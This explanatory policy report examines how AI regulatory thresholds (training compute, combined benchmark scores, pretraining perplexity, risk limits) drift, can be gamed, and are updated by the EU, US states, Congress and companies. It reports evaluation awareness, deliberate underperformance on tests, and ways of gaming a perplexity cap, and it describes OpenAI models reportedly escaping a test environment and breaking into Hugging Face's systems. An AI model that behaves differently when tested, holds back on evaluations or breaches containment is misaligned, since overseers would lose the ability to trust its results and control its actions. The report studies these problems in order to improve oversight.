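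Three cases are too few to prove this, and methyl bromide differed from the others technically as well as politically. A fumigant has to work on thousands of farms with different soils and pests, whereas a refrigerant can be tested in a laboratory and then used in millions of identical machines. The explanations also overlap, since the panel's own findings helped make a ban on CFCs seem certain.

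## What can an AI threshold measure, and how quickly does it go out of date?

The ozone panels argued, but seldom about what they were counting. A tonne of CFC-11 did about as much damage in 1996 as in 1986, and a customs officer could weigh it. None of the possible measures for an AI threshold is as stable. A regulator could base a threshold on the computation used to train a model, the model's test scores, how well it predicts text, or the harm it might do. The first three can go out of date within a few years, sometimes within months, and the last is very hard to measure.

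### Counting training compute

A language model consists mostly of learned numbers, its parameters, which the training process adjusts as the model works through a large body of text. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of the compute this takes:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

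The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the next token takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) ≈ 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP

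That is just above the EU's threshold of 10^25. With 16 trillion tokens, the model would be just below it, at 0.96 × 10^25, though the two versions would probably have similar abilities.

Heim and Koessler (2024) also show in *Training Compute Thresholds* how to estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. The true figure is usually somewhat lower, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A company that rents out the chips can make this estimate without seeing the model, so officials can use it to check the developer's figure.

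Heim and Koessler considered compute the best measure available in 2024 for choosing which models to examine more closely. Models trained with more compute generally make better predictions, and models that predict better tend to have more abilities, some of them dangerous. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold usually gets a weaker model. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a threshold tends to exempt universities and small firms that cannot afford large ones.

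### How a fixed line drifts

The threshold is fixed at 10^25 operations of training compute. As companies spend more on training, more models exceed it. Methods also improve, so a developer can build an equally capable model with less compute and stay below the threshold.

Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. The gain from better methods is harder to measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates it by comparing models' capabilities with the compute used to train them. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, and that a regulator sets the threshold at the compute used in the largest training run at the time.

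| Years since the threshold was set | Largest training run | Compute needed to match the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × threshold | 1 × threshold |
| 1 | 4 × threshold | 1/3 of threshold |
| 2 | 16 × threshold | 1/9 of threshold |
| 3 | 64 × threshold | 1/27 of threshold |

After three years, a developer could match the model that was originally at the 10^25 FLOP threshold using only about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, so the rule would not apply. The largest run would use 64 times as much compute, 27 times as efficiently, so matching it with the old methods would take about 1,700 times the original compute. Heim and Koessler call this adjusted quantity "effective compute" and consider it a better guide to risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure.

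Whether the regulator should raise or lower the threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. If the worry is a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a dangerous virus, the threshold should come down as models need less computing power to gain that ability. If the purpose is to watch the most advanced models, it should go up. The EU law leans towards the second purpose, because it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models.

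Heim and Koessler give other reasons for moving the threshold up or down. Regulators may learn that models just above it are fairly harmless, or that criminals have become better at using them. Society may also adapt. A country whose hospitals and power companies have improved their computer security can tolerate models that would have been too risky before.

Lowering the threshold also has a practical limit. As chips get cheaper and methods improve, a threshold that is repeatedly lowered to cover models of the same ability would soon apply to start-ups and university laboratories. Eventually there would be too many models for anyone to check.

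### What training compute leaves out

Developers train most leading models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In the second, reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as maths or programming problems, and the training process adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, because later training usually took about 1% as much and repeating the calculation after every small change would be impractical. The largest figure they knew of for later training, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. But they acknowledged that improvements made after pretraining could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained on 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained on up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold.

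Their advice on this point is out of date, because developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many tests on one scale, began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024. That was roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The timing alone doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the change.

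The EU took a broader approach than Heim and Koessler recommended. The introductory text of its law suggests counting all the compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning (further training for particular purposes) and generating artificial training data. The total therefore includes reinforcement learning, but every operation still counts equally, even though one spent on reinforcement learning may add more or less ability than one spent on pretraining.

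A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. Suppose the large model has a trillion parameters and generates 100 billion tokens of training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds only 2 × 10^23 FLOP to the small model's total. The large model may have taken 10^26 FLOP to train, but the small one can gain much of its ability and stay well under 10^25 FLOP, unless the regulator also counts the large model's training.

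Finally, a threshold based on training compute doesn't count the compute a model uses when it runs. A reasoning model often does better with more time on each problem, and a company can run many copies at once and keep the best answer. Customers who pay for more running time may therefore get better results from a model than its training compute would suggest.

### Combining tests into one score

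Training compute is only an indirect sign of ability, so a regulator could test ability directly. The EU law allows this, because passing 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. The underlying legal test is whether the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, asked outside experts how to answer that question. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest combining several benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. The proposal does not represent the Commission's position. Its worked example uses four benchmarks:

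- MMLU-Pro, a broad test with ten possible answers to each question
- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a mathematics test
- HumanEval, a set of programming tasks

The full set would add two tests of whether a model can work through longer jobs, such as fixing faults in real software.

The regulator first makes a table of scores, with a row for each model (more than 30 in the example) and a column for each benchmark. From each score it subtracts the benchmark's average, then divides by the spread of scores on that benchmark, so that easy and hard tests become comparable. It then uses principal components analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. Models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in programming, so this sum mostly reflects general ability.

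To score a model, the regulator writes each benchmark result as a fraction and multiplies it by the weight the analysis gives that benchmark. The table shows this calculation for an imaginary model, using the weights from the example.

| Benchmark | Weight | Model's result | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.70 | 1.82 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.45 | 1.47 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
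| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.85 | 1.68 |

The last column adds up to 6.12. The formula then subtracts a constant, 5.25, which leaves a score of about 0.87. The example sets the threshold at 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so this model would fall below it. If the model got 55% on GPQA-diamond instead, its score would rise to 1.20 and it would count as having high-impact capabilities.

In a simpler version of the statistical method, which puts every test on a scale from 0 to 1, the four weights are all almost exactly a quarter. An ordinary average would therefore have given nearly the same result, and officials could explain it much more easily to a company that objected.

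The analysis also cannot determine the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o only as an example of a reference model and leave the actual choice to the enforcement authority, on legal, policy and risk grounds. Experts could calculate the score and still disagree about which model should mark the boundary.

To save money, weaker models would take only the cheapest tests. A model that scored under 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing. The science and mathematics questions would then screen out more models, and the longest and most expensive tests would come last. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest using 50 of the 500 tasks in the software test.

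They also recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months, possibly with the help of an expert group. The threshold would normally rise as the leading models improved, and the rules would stop covering some older models. This follows from the law's definition of high-impact capabilities, but it is a problem for safety, because a model that could help someone break into a bank's computers in January can still do so in July, even if better models have come out since.

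The formula would leave little room for a rising threshold anyway, because perfect marks on all four tests give a score of only 4.90. Before the threshold reached that score, a regulator would have to add harder tests, recalculate the weights and test the reference model again. Scores from before and after the change would not be directly comparable.

### A second trigger for harmful behaviour

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, points out that a model with unremarkable general scores might still be dangerous, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack. He proposes two triggers, one based on general capability and the other on safety benchmarks, which test whether a model produces harmful output or behaves in harmful ways.

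The safety tests would cover the main risks in the EU's code of practice for AI developers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Every model would first take a fairly cheap capability test and some quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models would go on to the more expensive safety tests if they did well enough on the capability test or if their developers intended them for sensitive fields such as medicine or power supply.

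This order saves money but weakens the case for having a second trigger. A model with modest general scores and unusual knowledge of toxic chemicals would probably not be given the chemical weapons test if its developer described it as an ordinary assistant. Vanschoren's quick checks might detect a manipulative model at this stage, but they would not test for knowledge of weapons.

The safety tests are also less mature than the capability tests. Vanschoren describes cybersecurity testing as fairly advanced, but testing for manipulation and loss of control as at an early stage. Some results are still useful. On AILuminate, a benchmark covering 12 kinds of hazard, many models gave unacceptable answers more than 10% of the time. But a failure rate depends on which questions the testers ask, and a few failures on weapons questions may matter more than many on rude language.

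### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) that developers should compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining, a measure that falls between compute and test scores. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on this and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

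For each token in a piece of text it has not seen before, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The measure depends on the probability it gave to the one that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is about 0.69. Lower is better on both measures, so a model that always gave the correct token a 25% chance would do worse, with a perplexity of 4 and a loss of about 1.39.

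Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain, even if the compute stays the same. Leading models also don't all soon reach a perfect score at predicting text, as they can on a set of exam questions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

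overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the figures OpenAI published with the proposal, including a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

The trend has recently become much steeper. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures for 13 OpenAI models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken more than two and a half years at the earlier rate but takes less than five months at the later one, so a limit that looked distant in 2025 could have become urgent by summer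 2026.

Some of the apparent acceleration may come from how OpenAI measured it. The company tested the models on a small sample of its own code, and newer models have trained more heavily on code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz (2026), the AI newsletter writer who reports Ord's view in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts it.

### Kaplan's objections

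Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

**It leaves out reinforcement learning.** *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese technology news report, gives the comparison Kaplan used. The scores measure overall capability after all training.

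| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. OpenAI's own graph supports Kaplan here. Mowshowitz points out that it shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Someone tracking only pretraining would have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

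**Companies could easily game a perplexity limit.** They could change how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z, and so assigns zero probability to every token containing one. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text would make the model's perplexity infinite. The model would then count as extremely weak under the limit, even if it was highly capable.

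Anybody would spot that trick, but subtler versions might be hard to tell from ordinary changes in training. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to check for hidden ability.

**A limit that applied only to pretraining could push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, the second stage of training.** Kaplan thinks this stage carries a greater risk of producing models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that models practise on, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

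Pachocki had anticipated some of these problems. According to Larsen and colleagues, he named four: loss is hard to compare between companies, it does not correspond to any particular danger, it does not measure progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

The first of these problems is probably the easiest to fix. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Even on the same text, the average loss per token depends on how a model divides the text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a paragraph equally well, each with a total loss of 80. If one divides the paragraph into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes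 this difference. A third party could then give every company the same fresh text, as Larsen and colleagues suggest.

The neglect of reinforcement learning is more serious. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Capability scores rose by about 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, compared with about 13.3 points a year overall for the best downloadable models. On these figures, a perplexity cap would at most halve the pace of progress.

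The true share is uncertain. Ivanov's range for the pace that would remain is 35% to 75%, and he is not sure the result applies to the leading companies' unreleased methods. The share might also change under a real cap, because companies would then have a stronger reason to improve everything the cap did not cover. Perplexity on code and on web text gave similar results, though, which suggests that OpenAI's use of code was not a major flaw.

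A cap could also lead to a sudden jump in progress later. Companies would go on finding better training methods without using them in large runs, and the jump could come if somebody stole these methods or the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also like limits on research into pretraining methods. They still support a perplexity limit as a first step, provided that a reasonable third party decides whether companies have kept to it. Pachocki does not say in his post who that would be.

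Kaplan's objections make a strong case against relying on perplexity alone, but they don't show that it is useless. He wants developers to track it alongside a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had also asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so their positions are closer than some headlines suggested. They disagree mainly about how much to rely on perplexity.

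### Why a test score can mislead

Kaplan's extra measures depend on testing finished models, which has problems of its own.

Benchmarks become saturated, meaning that the leading models all score near the top and the test no longer shows which is better. The newsletter Understanding AI traces this history for MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. The best model scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't seen the answers can hardly score above 93%. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

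Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark once the three best models came within one percentage point of the maximum. That seems too strict, because MMLU stopped being informative at around 90%, nearly three points below even its corrected maximum.

The study's tests show how little time a regulator might have before a test goes out of date. The researchers thought HumanEval, one of the four terms in their formula, might no longer separate the leading models by May 2025, before the study came out. They described GPQA-diamond as clearly unsaturated in February 2025. Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, answered 94.6% of its questions correctly, and that the leading models all score between 91% and 95%. The same model got 93.9% on the software test.

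A regulator can replace old tests with harder ones, but it has to notice in time that they are needed and agree on the replacements. Companies can also train their models on published questions, deliberately or by accident. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some questions secret, though companies could not then check their own models against them.

#### Bringing out what a model can do

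A test shows only what a model did under particular conditions. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by phrasing questions well, giving it more time or connecting it to other software. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that this software, known as scaffolding, remains a key factor in how much leading systems can do. A model that fails a task in a plain chat window may succeed once it can search the web and run its own programs.

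Testers also need enough access. A 2024 forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that outside evaluators with only shallow access might miss dangerous abilities that users would later bring out. Users have far more time and can try techniques invented after the test.

Test results are better evidence that a model can do a dangerous task than that it can't, because a model may fail only because the testers didn't try hard enough. A regulator that sets a capability threshold exactly where models become dangerous will therefore catch some of them too late, and should probably set the threshold lower.

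Companies may also have a reason to do badly on a test, because a developer gains by scoring just below the level at which a rule imposes extra duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a ban on training against the test questions, backed by statistical checks and whistleblowers. If the regulator gets a much better result using the method the company said it used, the regulator's result should count.

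They also expect reputation to help, because a low score makes a model look weak to customers. That is plausible for tests of mathematics or programming, but much less plausible for a test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent, because a low score on that test is good publicity.

#### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a refrigerant, an AI model may behave differently in a test than in use. Some models now write in their reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation, and if a model acts differently when it recognises a test, the result is a poor guide to how it will act in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

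The effect depends on what the test measures. Recognising a test does not help a model solve a mathematics problem it could not otherwise solve, so a high capability score is still good evidence of ability. A low score is less reassuring, because the model might be holding back. Tests of behaviour are generally more affected, because a model can refuse every harmful request in what looks like an evaluation and still agree to one from a user it takes to be real. Vanschoren's second trigger is therefore more vulnerable than his first.

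Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, for example by copying the files and messages of an actual workplace, but more capable models may get better at spotting artificial details. Evaluators can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised the test, but this works only while models write down their reasoning fully and accurately. A regulator should record how often a model appeared to recognise the test, and treat a clean result with more caution if it did so often.

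### Using the measures together

To address this kind of difficulty, Koessler and colleagues use compute as a first filter, capability as the main trigger for safeguards, and risk as a guide for setting the capability threshold.

The division makes each measure's faults easier to tolerate. A compute threshold that triggers only a notification and some tests should err on the low side, because nobody outside the company might test the models that a higher threshold misses. Heim and Koessler also suggest combining compute with other signs, such as a model's number of users. Counting users would help with distilled models, which can be cheap to train and still reach millions of people, but it works only after release.

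The capability tests come later and cost more, but they can detect gains from reinforcement learning and better methods. Perplexity could serve as an early warning between the two, since it can be measured once pretraining ends. If a model's loss fell much faster than expected for its compute, officials would know to test it sooner.

The risk threshold is the hardest part to put into practice. Suppose a government decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than one percentage point. If analysts believe that 20 groups a year would attempt an attack with the model's help, the model can raise each group's chance of success by at most about 0.05 percentage points. Evaluators then have to work out what level of test performance corresponds to that much help, perhaps by comparing how well volunteers do harmless versions of the laboratory work with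 and without the model. Nobody knows the number of groups with any precision, and if it were 200 instead of 20, the permitted increase would fall to 0.005 points and the capability threshold would have to be much lower.

Koessler and colleagues accept that such risk estimates are still highly unreliable, and they warn that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low ones. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions about AI models without settling them automatically.

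They still think stating the limit is useful. If a company writes down how much risk it will accept before an expensive training run, it will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever it found is tolerable. A stated limit also lets regulators compare spending on different dangers, and lets developers replace a safeguard with a better one that keeps the risk equally low.

A risk threshold should also last longer than the numbers that depend on it. In the example, better evidence about the groups, a more realistic test or a new model could change the capability threshold several times a year. The limit of one percentage point would change only if the government changed its mind about how much danger to accept in return for the benefits of AI, which tests cannot determine.

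## Who can change AI thresholds now, and have they?

Most AI thresholds need regular updating, because better training methods and bigger budgets keep changing which models a given threshold covers. The EU and California have each given officials some role in updating theirs, but as of early December 2026 neither appears to have changed its compute threshold. Companies have rewritten their own capability thresholds several times, and they also decide when they have crossed one.

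### How the EU can change its number

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act contains the presumption that brings models trained on more than 10^25 FLOP under the systemic-risk rules.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change this number without a new law. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must change it when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, such as when algorithms or chips have become more efficient. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators, so it could adopt something like the combined test score that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed.

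The Commission makes such changes through a delegated act, a measure that amends the less essential parts of a law. It first consults experts from the member states, then adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and to the Council, which represents national governments. Each has three months to object and can extend this by another three. Either can block the act but not rewrite it. If neither objects, the new number applies across the EU.

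An objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, so a few governments could not block a change. In principle, this process is faster than an ozone adjustment, which takes effect at least a year after it is proposed.

The weakness is that nothing forces the Commission to begin an update. The Act requires one "when necessary" but sets no date for checking and leaves the judgement to the Commission.

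### Moving a single model across the line

The Commission can also deal with models one at a time, which makes an outdated number less harmful.

Suppose a company plans a model that will take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the company can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The company bears the burden of proof, and if its arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the model stays under the stricter rules.

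A model trained on 8 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold, but the Commission can still designate it if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's size, its test results and how many businesses and people use it. The Commission can also update these criteria by delegated act. After six months, a developer can ask the Commission to reassess the designation if it has new reasons.

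These routes suit unusual models better than a threshold that is wrong for most models, because somebody has to examine each case. The Commission's powers to demand documents, test models and fine developers took effect on 2 August 2026. The evaluation unit had 36 people at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If 100 models exceeded the threshold and developers contested it for half of them, the unit would have 50 arguments to assess on top of its other work.

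### The scientific panel

The EU also has a standing body of independent experts, the AI Act's scientific panel. It can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk rules. The Commission then decides whether to designate the model as having systemic risk.

An alert therefore concerns a particular model. The panel can also advise the AI Office on how to classify models generally, but Article 51 does not require the Commission to consult the panel before changing the threshold, or to give reasons for ignoring its advice.

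The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026, almost two years after the Act came into force. They serve in a personal capacity, as TEAP's members do. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

Most of the panel's work so far has been about incidents. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the case affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards.

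The panel first met in person on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes discussions of the panel's first priorities: evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The threshold is not on that list, but the AI Office invited members to propose other topics, so the panel could still take it up.

It would be unfair to expect much more from a five-month-old panel that spent its first autumn on an emergency, but the threshold was a well-known problem before the panel existed.

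### Has the Commission used its power?

Some of the clearest warnings about the EU's threshold came from independent experts the Commission had appointed. In 2025, they finished drafting the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the systemic-risk rules. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs said they had written the chapter "assuming only about 5-15 providers" would be subject to those rules. They thought the 10^25 threshold might have been right when the Act passed and it covered a handful of models, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

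One company can have a dozen models above the threshold, but hundreds of models would probably come from more than 15 companies. The chapter's requirements suit a large laboratory, and a much smaller firm might struggle to meet them.

The drafters suggested that the Commission could update the compute threshold, create a quick and reliable way for developers to contest the presumption, or explore thresholds that use capability as well as compute. It could also announce that it would enforce the rules only for risks specific to the most advanced models. The drafters worried that tracking frontier developments was "nobody's job" at the AI Office, and they asked for a technical foresight unit.

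By April 2026, EU governments and other experts had also called for the threshold to be updated, and tens of models looked likely to pass it within months. The Commission had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Parliament and the Council could have changed the threshold in July, when they amended many parts of the AI Act, but they left the 10^25 presumption as it was. There is no sign that the Commission has changed it since.

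Waiting has some defensible reasons behind it. Companies had been preparing for 10^25, and a new number just before enforcement began would have disrupted their plans. Raising the threshold would also have released some developers from safety duties in the same summer as the Hugging Face attack. But the Commission has not published a decision to wait that these reasons could support. A fixed review date would at least have made it say whether it thought 10^25 was still right.

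### The first American number

The United States began with a higher figure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

Both numbers were meant to be temporary. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to consult other departments and the intelligence services, write technical conditions to replace them, and update those conditions regularly. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that kept 10^26. It had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order.

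After the order ended, its general figure of 10^26 reappeared in California's law, in a September 2025 bill on federal testing described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, and in the leading federal bill of 2026. Using the same number everywhere makes compliance simpler, but the repetition is weak evidence that 10^26 is still a sensible threshold, since later drafters may simply have copied it.

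### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the statute's text, as reproduced by CounselStack, that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major modification. Integer and floating-point operations both count, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by switching from one to the other.

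The law classes frontier developers as large if their revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, and gives them extra duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

The California Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year and recommend any changes. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Only the state legislature can act on them.

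This is the closest equivalent in current AI law to the ozone treaty's review cycle, because it has both a date and a named adviser. Its weakness is that legislators can ignore the advice. They may soon have to decide whether to act on it, as a legal analysis on JD Supra cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act contain very similar transparency requirements. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) compares who can make rules under each law. New York's Department of Financial Services can write some rules, though Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as closely as a federal department could. The Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to make rules, so the legislature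 would have to make any change to its definitions.

### Bills in Congress

The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would put an official in charge of the compute threshold. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The threshold would start at 10^26 operations, counting the original training and major updates.

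According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), an under secretary in the Commerce Department could adjust the threshold by rule as technology changed. An American agency normally makes a rule by publishing a draft, inviting public comments, responding to the important ones and issuing a final version, which companies can challenge in court. This usually takes longer than the EU's procedure, but it does not require another vote in Congress.

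Such an explicit power matters because, as Bullock notes, courts have recently been sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into vague laws. If an official changed the threshold under a general authority to "administer" the Act, a company newly covered as a result would have good grounds to sue.

The bill also contains a kind of risk threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. This definition sets the severity but leaves the likelihood to judgement. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside auditors to assess whether they were keeping such risks acceptably low. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to a summary from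 Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026).

An incident-reporting bill published by Rep. Moran's office (2026) would have the Secretary set the thresholds, giving particular weight to what a model can do. The older *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (ETO AGORA, 2024) resembles California's approach, in that the Commerce Department would recommend changes at least every two years and Congress would decide whether to make them.

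Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October 2026 and sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for auditors or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. Anthropic has since said it will revise the wording on state laws.

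Congress has passed none of these proposals. In August, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act was pushing for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Like Anthropic's draft, the bill would override the state laws on frontier models, and California's yearly review would then lose most of its purpose.

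The federal government has also acted without a threshold. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock argues that, whether or not this was wise, the government had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes, and the company got no due process. An agreed threshold would not have guaranteed a better decision, but Anthropic would have known in advance what kind of model would lead the government to intervene.

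### Companies revise their own thresholds

The decision to add a safeguard or hold back a model usually depends on a capability threshold, and the companies write those themselves.

European and Californian law lets AI companies set and change their own thresholds, within limits. Under the EU's code of practice, each company that signs must define its own risk tiers, justify them and describe the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. When it changes its framework, it must record how and why. The AI Office can therefore see when a company lowers the standards it chose for itself.

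California requires large developers to publish a framework but has little control over its quality. Bullock gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies by publishing a document that describes its approach in cursory, general terms.

Anthropic takes its policy fairly seriously, and its threshold for AI-accelerated research shows how a company revises its own rules. Anthropic first published the policy in 2023 and has rewritten it several times. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the current version, which the company can meet in either of two ways.

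- A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- AI could double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought otherwise.

The second route also requires that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, since hiring more staff or buying more chips could speed up progress too. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic can decide that it has met the threshold if it observes or expects such a doubling.

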